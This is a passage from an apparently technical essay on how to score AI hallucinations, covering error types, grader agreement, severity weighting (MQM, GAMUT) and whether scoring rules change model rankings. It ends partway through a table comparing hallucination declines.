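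Schemes for classifying code errors seldom separate an invented name from a real name in the wrong place, since the program crashes either way. Zhang and colleagues' category for misused functions covers three of the table's rows. The table fits code worst because it describes mistakes about the things a program refers to, while most errors in modern code lie in what the program does. A function that ignores the time zone could count as a wrong detail or a missing requirement, and a badly chosen algorithm doesn't fit any row.

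Schemes for classifying legal AI errors neglect omissions. A court that finds a false case can write about it, but a database of court decisions will rarely include an authority that the lawyer should have cited and didn't. The Stanford study of legal research tools was also lenient about omissions. It counted overruled cases as misgrounded, so the totals can't be used to tell how often the only problem was outdated law.

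Even a shared term can have different meanings in different studies. In *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a test of 827 questions in Arabic, a "partial hallucination" is an answer that gets the main point right and then adds invented facts. The researchers look for these among the answers they classed as not hallucinated. In the BibTeX study, a "partially correct" value overlaps with the right one but counts as an error. Pooling the two studies' "partial" outputs would therefore mix answers classed as not hallucinated with answers classed as errors.

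### Whether graders agree on the type

Counts by type are useful only if a second grader would produce similar counts. Rao and Callison-Burch gave a person the same instructions as their judge model and had them relabel 521 of the fields that the model had labelled fabricated, partially correct or substituted. Each row of the table covers one of the judge's labels and shows how the person labelled those fields.

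| Judge's label | Person: fabricated | Person: partially correct | Person: substituted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 98 | 44 | 16 | 158 |
| Partially correct | 1 | 252 | 12 | 265 |
| Substituted | 13 | 16 | 69 | 98 |
| **Total** | 112 | 312 | 97 | 521 |

The two gave the same label to 98 + 252 + 69 = 419 fields, or 80.4%. Some of that agreement is luck. The judge called 51% of the fields partially correct and the person called 60% of them that, so if both had handed out labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "partially correct" for about 30.5% of fields. The same calculation gives 6.5% for "fabricated" and 3.5% for "substituted", a total of 40.5%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the graders covered:

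κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.804 − 0.405)/(1 − 0.405) = 0.67.

Values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" on a widely used scale. Rao and Callison-Burch set themselves a stricter cutoff of 0.70, and this result is just below it.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a high kappa. On titles, the two graders agreed 96.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.54 because nearly all the titles were partially correct, so they would have agreed about 93% of the time by chance. On page numbers, they agreed less often (81.5%) but had a higher kappa (0.67).

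The table also shows that similar totals can hide disagreement. The judge found 98 substitutions and the person found 97, but they agreed on only 69. The judge found 158 fabrications and the person found 112, and most of that gap comes from one unclear rule. In 37 cases, a model filed a journal article under the catch-all type "misc", and the judge called the type fabricated while the person called it partially correct.

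The judge and the person also disagreed over digital object identifiers, because a preprint and its published version have different ones. The judge tended to see a substitution where the person saw another version of the same paper. The study attributes all 29 disagreements over identifiers to this pattern, although its table allows for at most 16. Leaving out identifiers and publication types raises kappa to 0.84, which is encouraging about the other fields. But a published count has to include these two fields, so it needs a rule for settling the disagreements.

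Using fewer labels would also help. Merging "fabricated" and "substituted" would raise agreement in the table from 80.4% to 86.0% and kappa to 0.72. Part of the problem is that "fabricated" is a leftover category that includes real values the judge couldn't trace.

This is the main drawback of reporting by type. All three labels count as errors, so a single accuracy score barely changes when graders disagree about which one applies. Rao and Callison-Burch put the effect at under 0.2 percentage points. A developer who relies on the split between fabricated and substituted values needs much better labels than one who relies on the total.

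A single score depends on where the line between right and wrong is drawn. In the BibTeX study, the stricter rule for matching authors lowered accuracy on the author field from 90.7% to 79.6%. Of the 310 entries that failed only the stricter test, a third left out co-authors, 17% added authors and 23% listed largely different people. The rest differed only in how names were written. Neither percentage shows these differences.

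### References with two errors at once

Some error categories overlap because they describe different aspects of an answer. In Ansari's scheme for the 100 NeurIPS references, for example, one reference can have both a plausible invented title and a link to another paper. The main code records the fault a reviewer would notice first, and the secondary code records another.

| Category | Main code | Secondary code | Either |
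|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | 1 | 67 |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | 29 | 33 |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | 63 | 64 |

Invented but plausible titles make up 1% of the references when only the main code counts and 64% when both codes count. Working links to the wrong paper rise from 4% to 33%. Someone designing a checking tool would reach opposite conclusions about whether links deserve attention, depending on which count they used.

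The choice of main code is often arguable. One reference, to a paper called "Mineclip", has an invented title and a preprint number that leads to an unrelated paper. Ansari describes it as a total fabrication combined with identifier hijacking, though a total fabrication is defined as having an invented identifier too. A second coder might have chosen hijacking as the main code. With only one coder, nobody can calculate a kappa for these categories.

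Error types also overlap outside citations. The swapped digits in "*Robers*, 527 U.S. 639" are a wrong detail, and the citation now leads to a different real case. A grader can record both errors by answering yes or no for each type, instead of having to choose the one that matters more. The counts for each type will then add up to more than the number of faulty references, so a report also needs to give the number of references with at least one error.

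### Whether yes-or-no checks are steadier

Chen and colleagues at Meta make a general argument for this approach in their paper on GAMUT, a test of whether long answers are complete. They say judge models are far more consistent on yes-or-no checks than on richer judgements, and they cite two studies for the view that checklists raise agreement.

The first study, *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), had 12 models judge news summaries and chatbot replies. G-Eval, an established method, asks a judge to rate a quality such as coherence on a numerical scale. CheckEval replaces the rating with about 25 narrow yes-or-no questions per quality, such as whether every word is spelled correctly, and the score is the share answered yes. With CheckEval, agreement among the 12 models rose from a kappa of 0.19 to 0.48 on summaries, and from 0.34 to 0.45 on chatbot replies. The largest models reached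 0.67 on both tasks, while the smallest reached 0.24 on summaries and 0.17 on chatbot replies. Three people who used the checklist to judge the relevance of summaries had a kappa of 0.53.

The summary result is large, but the new questions were narrower as well as binary, and Lee and colleagues say the answer format alone doesn't explain the gain. The form of kappa they used also treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, which lowers the agreement score for rating scales. They concede that a yes or no works badly for a long, half-right text whose first half is good and whose second half is full of errors.

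GAMUT's other citation gives weaker support. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), by the two researchers behind the BibTeX study, tested a judge on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no question, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded qualities. But its graded scores were within one step of the reference 85% to 93% of the time. The highest kappa (0.72) was for naturalness, a graded quality, but that kappa gives credit for near misses, so it isn't comparable with the 0.64 for factual accuracy. Because only one question was yes-or-no, the effect of the format can't be separated from the effect of the subject. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend neither format in general. They suggest yes-or-no questions where there is a defensible threshold, and a scale where the intermediate steps are meaningful.

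Two other studies compare the formats on the same outputs. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), three judge models and human graders marked research reports against a list of requirements. The judge models were scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a judge applies each label, weighting rare and common labels equally. They scored 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. But part of the drop occurs because guesses are less often right with three labels. On evenly spread labels, a judge that guessed would score about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three.

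*DRBench Pro* (2026) also reports better agreement with two labels than with three for all three of its judges, on 3,695 judgements. However, the judges always chose among satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied, and the researchers merged the last two afterwards. Merging labels can raise raw agreement but never lower it, because graders who already agreed still agree. The result is a good reason to publish the coarser label, but it doesn't show that judges grade better when given only two options.

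### Evidence on the other side

Research on human graders partly points the other way. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people rated text more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. In its own experiment, 12 graduate students and six models scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between people and models was highest on 0–5 and lowest on 0–10, so it doesn't simply fall as a scale gets finer. The experiment had no yes-or-no condition, so the main question of how binary grading compares with finer scales remains open.

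Graders also often disagree on binary checks. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts marked whether answers to professional tasks met each criterion, and their kappa was only 0.59. *LexRubric* (2026) reports the same kappa between a judge model and legal experts who scored answers item by item. Agreement depends at least as much on the task as on the format. For reasoning problems, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 between judge and humans on whether an answer satisfied each requirement. They agreed on 89.3% of those verdicts but on only 80.7% of the steps to which the requirement applied, which suggests that it is harder to identify where an answer went right or wrong than whether it did.

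Yes-or-no scoring can also hide how graders treat half-right answers. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judge models with human experts in grading research plans on yes-or-no items. The judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' fail verdicts but only 22% to 49% of their pass verdicts. The paper's likely explanation is that people and models draw the line differently when a plan partly meets a requirement. Both were still judging by degree, then rounding to a yes or no in different directions.

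Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a way of clarifying grading instructions that made judge models more consistent on news summaries without bringing them closer to human experts. Simply listing the sub-criteria slightly lowered the judges' agreement, from 0.577 to 0.556 on a measure similar to kappa. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists don't always improve evaluation. On balance, narrow questions with clear answers do seem to make judges more consistent, but the evidence that two options are better than three for the same question is weaker than GAMUT's summary implies.

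### Building a grade from many checks

As a compromise, GAMUT keeps graded scores but doesn't let the judge choose them. The people who write the marking scheme describe a good answer in full, including which facts are essential, which lists are open-ended and which steps must come in order. Fixed rules then turn that description into separate checks. If a good answer should name at least two of seven acceptable dishes, the rules produce one important check, "mention at least 2 of the following", and a less important check for each dish. For a process, they produce one check per step and another for the order. The average question has about 15 checks, and the grade comes from adding them up.

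Combining many checks into one score reduces the effect of random grading errors. If a judge mislabels 15% of checks at random, a single verdict is unreliable, but the share passed out of 15 checks varies by only about 9 percentage points (one standard deviation) from one grading to the next, and the share out of 60 varies by less than 5. Adding checks doesn't reduce consistent bias, so a judge that fails every borderline case will still give scores that are too low.

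In GAMUT, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judges, ranked 14 models in the same order, and their scores for each model differed by at most 1.8 points. A smaller judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, kept roughly the same order but scored every model more leniently, by up to 11 points.

GAMUT's judge marks each check as met, partially met, missed or contradicted. Chen and colleagues added "contradicted" because a plain "not met" would treat a cautious omission and a confident falsehood alike. They added "partially met" because some answers are right but imprecise, such as one that gives a plant's genus but not its species. Even with each answer split into 15 small questions, 9% to 14% of the verdicts are "partially met", depending on the model.

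The same method would work for error types. The six rows of the cross-field table can become six questions about each reference, function or case: does it exist, is it the one intended, do the details match, does it support how it is used, is anything needed missing, and is it current? A report could give the number of failures on each question, and readers could combine the counts as they liked.

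Counts of each error type rank two models only when one does at least as well on every type. Otherwise, ranking them requires combining the counts. For example, GPT-5 left fewer BibTeX fields blank than Claude but filled in more fields incorrectly, so choosing between them requires deciding how many blank fields are as bad as one wrong value.

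## The case for weighting errors by the harm they do

Severity weights settle that choice by setting how much each kind of error counts. On the BibTeX study's figures, GPT-5 scores better if a wrong value counts the same as a blank, and Claude scores better if a wrong value counts as more than about one and a half blanks. Supporters of harm weighting would set the weight well above that, because a wrong value, unlike a blank, can mislead someone.

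### Minor and major errors in translation

Translation researchers have the most developed system of weights, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which grew out of two EU projects between 2012 and 2018. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it to compare the best systems from the 2020 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Professional translators highlighted each error in a segment of text and gave it a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency or style. A major error is a real mistake in meaning or grammar, a minor one is an imperfection, and a neutral one is a matter of taste.

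| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark up | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

Suppose a French leaflet tells patients to take a tablet before breakfast, and the translation reads "Take a tablet after the breakfast". The word "after" is a major error, which adds 5 points, and the stray "the" is a minor one, which adds 1. The total is 6, where 0 is perfect. A translation with the right instruction but five clumsy phrases scores 5. The safe translation is therefore rated better by only one point, a smaller gap than most patients would want.

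The weights change which errors affect the results most. In English-to-German translation, punctuation made up 20% of the errors the translators marked but under 2% of the machine systems' penalty points. Mistranslations made up 33% of the errors and 53% of the points.

WMT's raters had ranked one human translation last out of ten, but the MQM scores put it third, behind the other two human translations. The weights explain little of that change, because professional translators who rated each segment from 0 to 6 also put it third.

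### Where the 5 came from

Freitag and colleagues fixed the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 up to 10, the MQM standard's figure. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with a clear separation of the systems. This is a sensible statistical reason, but it has nothing to do with how much a mistranslation harms a reader. Many versions of MQM also have a "critical" level above "major", which would include errors such as a reversed drug instruction. Freitag and colleagues dropped that level, arguing that its definition often depends on context.

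The published totals for major and minor errors allow a rough test of other weights. If major and minor errors count the same, the human translations still come first in both language pairs, and the last-placed system stays last. In English to German, only close neighbours swap places. In Chinese to English, the seven systems in the middle end up within 0.08 points of one another, and most of them change places. The choice of weight therefore matters mainly when comparing systems that were already close, which is often the comparison a buyer cares about.

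### What translation graders do now

WMT has since moved most of its human grading away from fixed weights. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators for all but two language pairs marked minor and major errors to focus their attention, then chose a score from 0 to 100. The score was not calculated from the marks. The other two pairs kept MQM, where a minor error still generally counts as 1 and a major one as 5, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), a paper on Google's automatic translation graders.

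For 2026, WMT adopted a version in which annotators see several translations side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) ties the scores to how much repair a translation needs. A score of 85 to 100 means little or no proofreading, 45 to 60 means substantial revision, and 20 or less means starting again. These descriptions reflect the work errors cause more directly than "minor" and "major" do. In a trial on English to Japanese, showing three translations at once cut the time per segment from 78 seconds to 54 and narrowed the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. A gap of 17 points is still large, and it is one drawback of letting each annotator decide how much errors matter.

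The part of the conference that tests automatic graders still uses fixed weights. When a grader supplies only a list of errors, WMT (2026) converts the list into a score by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum of 0. A major error now counts as much as four minor ones, down from five.

The 2025 results show that such a formula can badly overrate translations. Translations from English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, averaged 1.2 major and 0.2 minor errors per segment, which the 2026 formula would turn into a score of about 88. The annotators gave even the best system an average of only 11.5. This is probably because the formula subtracts 10 for a major error whether the annotator marked a single word or most of a paragraph. WMT gives 0 to a translation with one major error covering the whole segment, but that rule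 would not apply if the mark stopped a few words short.

### How GAMUT scores a falsehood

GAMUT uses two sets of weights. One penalizes false statements more than omissions, and the other gives essential facts more weight than background. Chen and colleagues gave 14 models 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. In a typical question, the model has to identify a dish and explain how to prepare it.

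If *M* is the number of checks an answer meets, *P* the number it partially meets, *S* the number it misses and *C* the number it contradicts, the score is

*s* = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*)/(*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*).

An answer that meets six of ten checks and misses the other four scores 6/10 = 0.6. An answer that meets six and contradicts the other four scores (6 − 8)/(6 + 8), or about −0.14. A plain share of checks met would give both answers 0.6.

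A single falsehood lowers the score more than you would expect from the 2 in the formula, because *C* also appears in the denominator. An answer that meets nine checks and misses the tenth scores 0.9, which is 0.1 below a perfect score. If it contradicts the tenth check instead, it scores 7/11, or 0.64, which is 0.36 below a perfect score.

The judge's verdicts go through this formula separately for three tiers of importance. Answer-critical checks cover what a correct answer must contain, valuable checks cover what clearly improves it, and context checks cover useful background. The final score is

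0.6 × critical + 0.3 × valuable + 0.1 × context.

Chen and colleagues chose these weights so that an answer with all the critical content and nothing else would roughly pass. The average question has 5.9 critical, 5.8 valuable and 3.5 context checks, so one critical check counts about as much as two valuable checks or three and a half context checks. Fixing the weight of each tier also keeps a long list of context checks from outweighing the critical ones.

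The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7% on a scale from −100% to 100%. The table shows the top five models. Its last two columns give rough recalculated scores that pool the checks from all tiers, first with the published penalty of 2 for a contradiction and then with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Checks met (%) | Checks contradicted (%) | GAMUT score | Pooled, penalty 2 | Pooled, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
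| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 4.1 | 58.7 | 50.7 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.9 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3 | 2.6 | 53.1 | 45.7 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 5.9 | 51.8 | 43.5 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2 | 5.2 | 50.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer checks than any other model but left out a lot. It ranks third with a penalty of 2 and fifth with a penalty of 1, and it falls behind Gemini 2.5 Pro when the penalty is below about 1.5. Chen and colleagues give a good reason for penalising falsehoods more than omissions, but choosing 2 over 1 is a judgement call that changes which model ranks third.

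The tier weights matter less. When all three tiers have the same weight, only two adjacent pairs in the ranking of 14 models swap places, both in the lower half: GPT-4o with Qwen3-VL 235B, and Llama 4 Scout with Qwen3-VL 8B.

### A sum for expected harm

A weight based on harm would need to reflect how often people fail to notice an error as well as how much damage it then does. For each type of error *i*, let *f* be how often it occurs, *u* the chance that it goes unnoticed, and *c* the cost when it does. The expected harm is

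*H* = Σ *f*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ.

The severity weight for each type is then *u* × *c*. By this measure, the MQM weights look odd. The heaviest, 25, goes to garbled text that any reader would notice at once. A fluent sentence that reverses the meaning gets only 5, even though a reader who doesn't know the original language can't spot the error.

The next table compares two models on 1,000 references each. All the numbers are invented. One unit of harm is the trouble a wrong page number causes.

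| Error | Chance unnoticed | Cost | Model A: errors | Model A: harm | Model B: errors | Model B: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong page number | 0.9 | 1 | 70 | 63 | 10 | 9 |
| Invented paper | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 40 |
| Real paper that doesn't support the claim | 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 140 | 30 | 420 |
| **Total** | | | **100** | **283** | **50** | **469** |

Model B makes half as many errors but does about 1.7 times as much harm. Most of the difference comes from citing real papers that don't support the claim. In this example, these citations cause the same harm as invented papers when missed, but readers miss them far more often.

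Someone choosing between these models doesn't need to know exactly how much harm each kind of error does. If the other numbers stay the same and *c* is the harm done by an unsupported claim, Model A's total harm is 143 + 7*c* and Model B's is 49 + 21*c*. The two are equal when *c* is about 6.7. A buyer who is confident that an unsupported claim does at least ten times as much harm as a wrong page number can choose Model A without a more precise estimate.

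The sum leaves out errors that people catch, which still take time to fix. Adding (1 − *u*) × the burden of fixing the error for each type would include them. The sum also counts each harm in full, although a second false claim may do little damage if the first has already discredited the report.

### Points for a wrong title and a wrong date

Most published weights come from the judgement of the people who designed the score. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues, 2024) is an early example for AI-written references. It scored medical references from six chatbots by giving each reference penalty points for its errors. A wrong title, journal, author list or DOI added 2 points each. A wrong date, a wrong web link or a paper irrelevant to the topic added 1 point each, so the worst possible score was 11.

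They surveyed two librarians and 23 physicians about which details mattered, then agreed on the final list among themselves. In their discussion, they warn that a wrong title or DOI can stop a reader from finding the paper, whereas a wrong journal or author may not be much of an obstacle, yet an error in any of the four loses 2 points. A missing DOI also loses as many points as an invented one, so the score doesn't reflect the difference between missing and false information, which GAMUT was built to capture.

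These weights, applied to the title, authors, venue and date of the two NeurIPS references, take 5 points from the MuSR reference (2 for the authors, 2 for the venue and 1 for the year) and 4 from the Paolone reference (2 for the title and 2 for the journal). The MuSR reference gets the worse score even though it is the one that leads to a real paper. Weighting errors can go as wrong as counting them if the weights don't reflect what readers need.

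The published counts put the chatbots in the same order by average score whether all seven types of error count for 1 point or keep their original weights. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing had the worst median score, 11, followed by Perplexity with 7 and Elicit and SciSpace with 1. (Bard produced no references.) Elicit and SciSpace were the closest pair. Elicit got 40 dates wrong and SciSpace none, while SciSpace had four more wrong DOIs and a few more errors of other kinds. SciSpace would score worse than Elicit only if a wrong DOI counted more than nine times as much as a wrong date.

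A later study, *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, adapted the score but dropped the weights. It gives 1 point for an error in any of five fields, because its prompts didn't tell the chatbots which details to include. That is a reason for leniency about missing details, but it doesn't explain why a wrong year should count as much as a wrong title.

### Whether one set of weights can serve everyone

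The strongest objection to fixed weights is that the same kind of error does different amounts of harm in different settings. Kalai and colleagues point out that overstating the capacity of a lift is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study. Both errors could be wrong numbers, which would get the same label in any list of error types. The direction of the error also matters, since a sign that understates the lift's capacity only makes people wait for the next one. Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics don't require a judgment of severity.

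Another answer is to attach the weight to the question. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, do this in UniHall, a test of models that answer questions about images. Annotators give each question a risk level, *r*, from 1 to 5. If *m* is the model's hallucination score on a question, from 0 to 1, its overall score is

Σ *r* × *m* / Σ *r*.

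A model that gets one question wrong and one right has an unweighted error rate of 50%. If the question it got wrong has a risk level of 5 and the other has a level of 1, the weighted rate is 83%. With the levels swapped, it is 17%. Weighting handles the lift and the study question, but someone still has to assign the levels and decide that a 5 is exactly five times as bad as a 1.

The same error can also harm some users more than others. In the invented comparison above, Model A was the better choice for a reader who relies on the claims. But a copy editor who only has to get the reference list right, while a colleague checks the claims, might give a wrong page number a weight of 5 and an unsupported claim a weight of 1. With those weights, Model A's harm rises from 283 to 402 and Model B's falls from 469 to 106, so Model B is clearly better for the editor. Averaging the two users' weights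 would produce a score that suits neither.

A plain count of errors also uses weights, all equal to 1, so none of this justifies going back to one. In Freitag and colleagues' data, equal weights would make a misplaced quotation mark count as much as a sentence that means the opposite of the original. Binary scoring gives the first error all the weight and later errors none. For most uses, it is hard to argue that a weight of 1 is less arbitrary than a weight of 5.

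The dispute over who sets the weights matters less if graders record the errors first and weigh them afterwards. Freitag and colleagues recommended this for translation, because different uses call for different weights, and they released the individual marks for more than 100,000 segments. A hospital and a travel site can each apply their own weights to those marks without paying anyone to grade the translations again, which they couldn't do if annotators had chosen the scores directly.

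## Whether the scoring rule changes which model looks more reliable

A stricter scoring rule can lower every model's score without changing their ranking. It can also reverse the ranking of two models, or change how fast models seem to be improving. A buyer choosing a model cares mostly about the ranking, but anyone forecasting progress cares about the rate of improvement.

The scoring rule does change scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports hallucination rates from 0.7% to 40% for a single model, GPT-5 Thinking. The 0.7%, from OpenAI's chart of results with web access, is the share of false claims in long answers about broad concepts. The 40% is the share of SimpleQA's short questions that the model got wrong without web access. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things on different prompts.

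### How o3 and GPT-4o change places

The card also reports a test on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access checked four models' answers for errors. The table gives the values from OpenAI's chart, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Model | False claims (%) | Responses with a major error (%) | Correct claims per response | All claims per response |
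|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

o3 is very slightly better than GPT-4o on false claims but worse on responses with a major error. The two GPT-5 models rank first and second on both measures.

The claim-level rate counts minor and major errors, while the response-level rate counts only major ones. More serious errors by o3 might therefore contribute to the reversal, but the length of its responses is enough to explain it. If major errors occurred independently, the response-level rates would imply that 2.8% of o3's claims and 2.9% of GPT-4o's contained one, so o3 would again have a slightly lower error rate. On the same assumption, o3 would have had a major error in about 20% of responses if it had made only as many claims per response as GPT-4o.

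Both gaps are also small. Distinguishing 22.0% from 20.6% with reasonable confidence would take about 6,800 responses from each model, and distinguishing 12.7% from 12.9% would take more than 200,000 claims. The grading model adds further uncertainty because it agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that it tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. It is safest to treat the two models as tied on claims.

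The gap between o3 and GPT-4o depends far more on the prompts than on the scoring rule. When the models wrote FActScore biographies without web access, OpenAI found that 24.2% of o3's claims were false, compared with 5.6% of GPT-4o's. On SimpleQA, also without web access, o3 did better, getting 46% of questions wrong, compared with GPT-4o's 52%.

### What it takes to reverse an order

Response-level scoring penalizes longer answers. If errors are rare and independent, a model with a lower claim-level error rate will have a higher response-level error rate only if its answers are longer by a larger factor than the other model's claim-level rate is higher. GPT-4o's claim-level error rate was 1.02 times o3's, but o3 made 1.13 times as many claims, so o3 had the higher response-level error rate.

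Besides length, differences in how tightly models' errors cluster and how often they abstain can change which model ranks higher. Claude tied with Gemini on whole BibTeX entries despite getting 8.5 points fewer fields right, because its errors were more concentrated. Differences in abstention led AA-Omniscience to rank some cautious models above more accurate ones. The SimpleQA results in the GPT-5 card show how much abstention matters. The last column is 100 minus the other two.

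| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Not answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Main | 46 | 47 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| GPT-5 Thinking Nano | 11 | 31 | 58 |

Ranking these seven models by most right answers and by fewest wrong answers gives two orders with a rank correlation of −0.25, where 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The two small GPT-5 models cause all of the disagreement because they move from the bottom of one list to the top of the other. The other five models, which each answered at least 93% of the questions, are in the same order on both lists.

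### The same health answers under two rules

OpenAI's HealthBench tables allow a cleaner test, because they give two scores for the same answers, one with the deduction for length and one without it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers five from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. These are the rank correlations between the two scores, calculated from the tables:

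| Test | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On HealthBench, the deduction cuts GPT-5.1's score from 64.2 to 50.9 and moves it from first place to last. Its answers averaged 4,222 characters, far more than any other model's. The other four models stay in the same order, so GPT-5.1 alone accounts for the correlation of zero between the two rankings.

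In the later group, the order changes instead because the unadjusted HealthBench scores are so close, from 55.4 to 58.7, that even a small adjustment can move a model several places. OpenAI thinks the test is close to the point where noise hides any difference between leading models.

HealthBench Professional is the best evidence that the scoring rule often doesn't change the ranking. Its deductions are large, at 3.5 to 8.4 points, yet no model changes place in either group. The models' scores are further apart on this test, and GPT-5.1, which wrote the longest answers, was already last. Consensus is weaker evidence because its deduction never reaches a full point. GAMUT's ranking was similarly stable when its tiers of importance got equal weight.

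Two sets of five models are a small sample, and all the models come from one company, but the pattern agrees with the SimpleQA results. The ranking changes with the scoring rule when models have similar scores or when one model is unusually long-winded or cautious, and otherwise stays the same.

### How steady gains can look sudden

The best-known argument that all-or-nothing marking distorts trends comes from a dispute over "emergent abilities", skills that small models lack and larger ones seem to acquire abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that such marking created most of these jumps.

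The arithmetic is the same as for false claims in a long answer. If a model gets each of *L* steps right with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^*L*, while the average number of wrong steps is *L*(1 − *p*). For a task of 50 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Wrong steps, on average | Whole answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.92 | 4 | 1.5 |
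| 0.94 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 0.96 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60 |

The middle column falls steadily. The last column stays near zero for a while and then rises sharply, although the model has not changed suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with four models from the GPT-3 family. Under exact match, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. A larger test also showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero but too low for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice score of either 1 or 0.

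This argument is about trends and doesn't support the idea that binary scoring ranks models wrongly. For a task of fixed length, the model with the higher *p* also has the higher *p*^*L*, so the formula widens the gaps between models but can't change their order.

Some jumps seem to remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), one of the papers Schaeffer and colleagues were answering, had rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit and found a jump under all of them. This defence is partial because Schaeffer and colleagues count one version of those metrics, ROUGE, among the rules that can produce a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is a stronger reply. It scored two multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the right answer, which has no cutoff, and still found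 that performance rose sharply only once the model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match with a continuous score, the error on each answer's worst token (a token is a word or part of one), and found that models trained to add still fell into two separate groups, good and bad. As with exact match, one bad token is enough to give the whole answer a bad score.

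*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps across BIG-Bench. Part of their analysis used a statistic that divides the total gain by the size of a typical step. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the jump from 20% to 90%. Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the suddenness as contested. The replies give good reason to think that some jumps are real, but they don't affect the arithmetic in the table, so a sudden rise in exact-match scores is weak evidence of a sudden change in a model.

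### How fast hallucination is falling

The choice between scoring claims and scoring responses also changes how fast OpenAI's models appear to improve. The first row of the next table comes from the GPT-5 card, and its response figures cover major errors only. The second row comes from OpenAI's launch statement, as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*, and the third comes from the GPT-5.5 card.

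| Newer model against older | Fall in false claims (%) | Fall in responses with an error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.2 | 33 | 18 |
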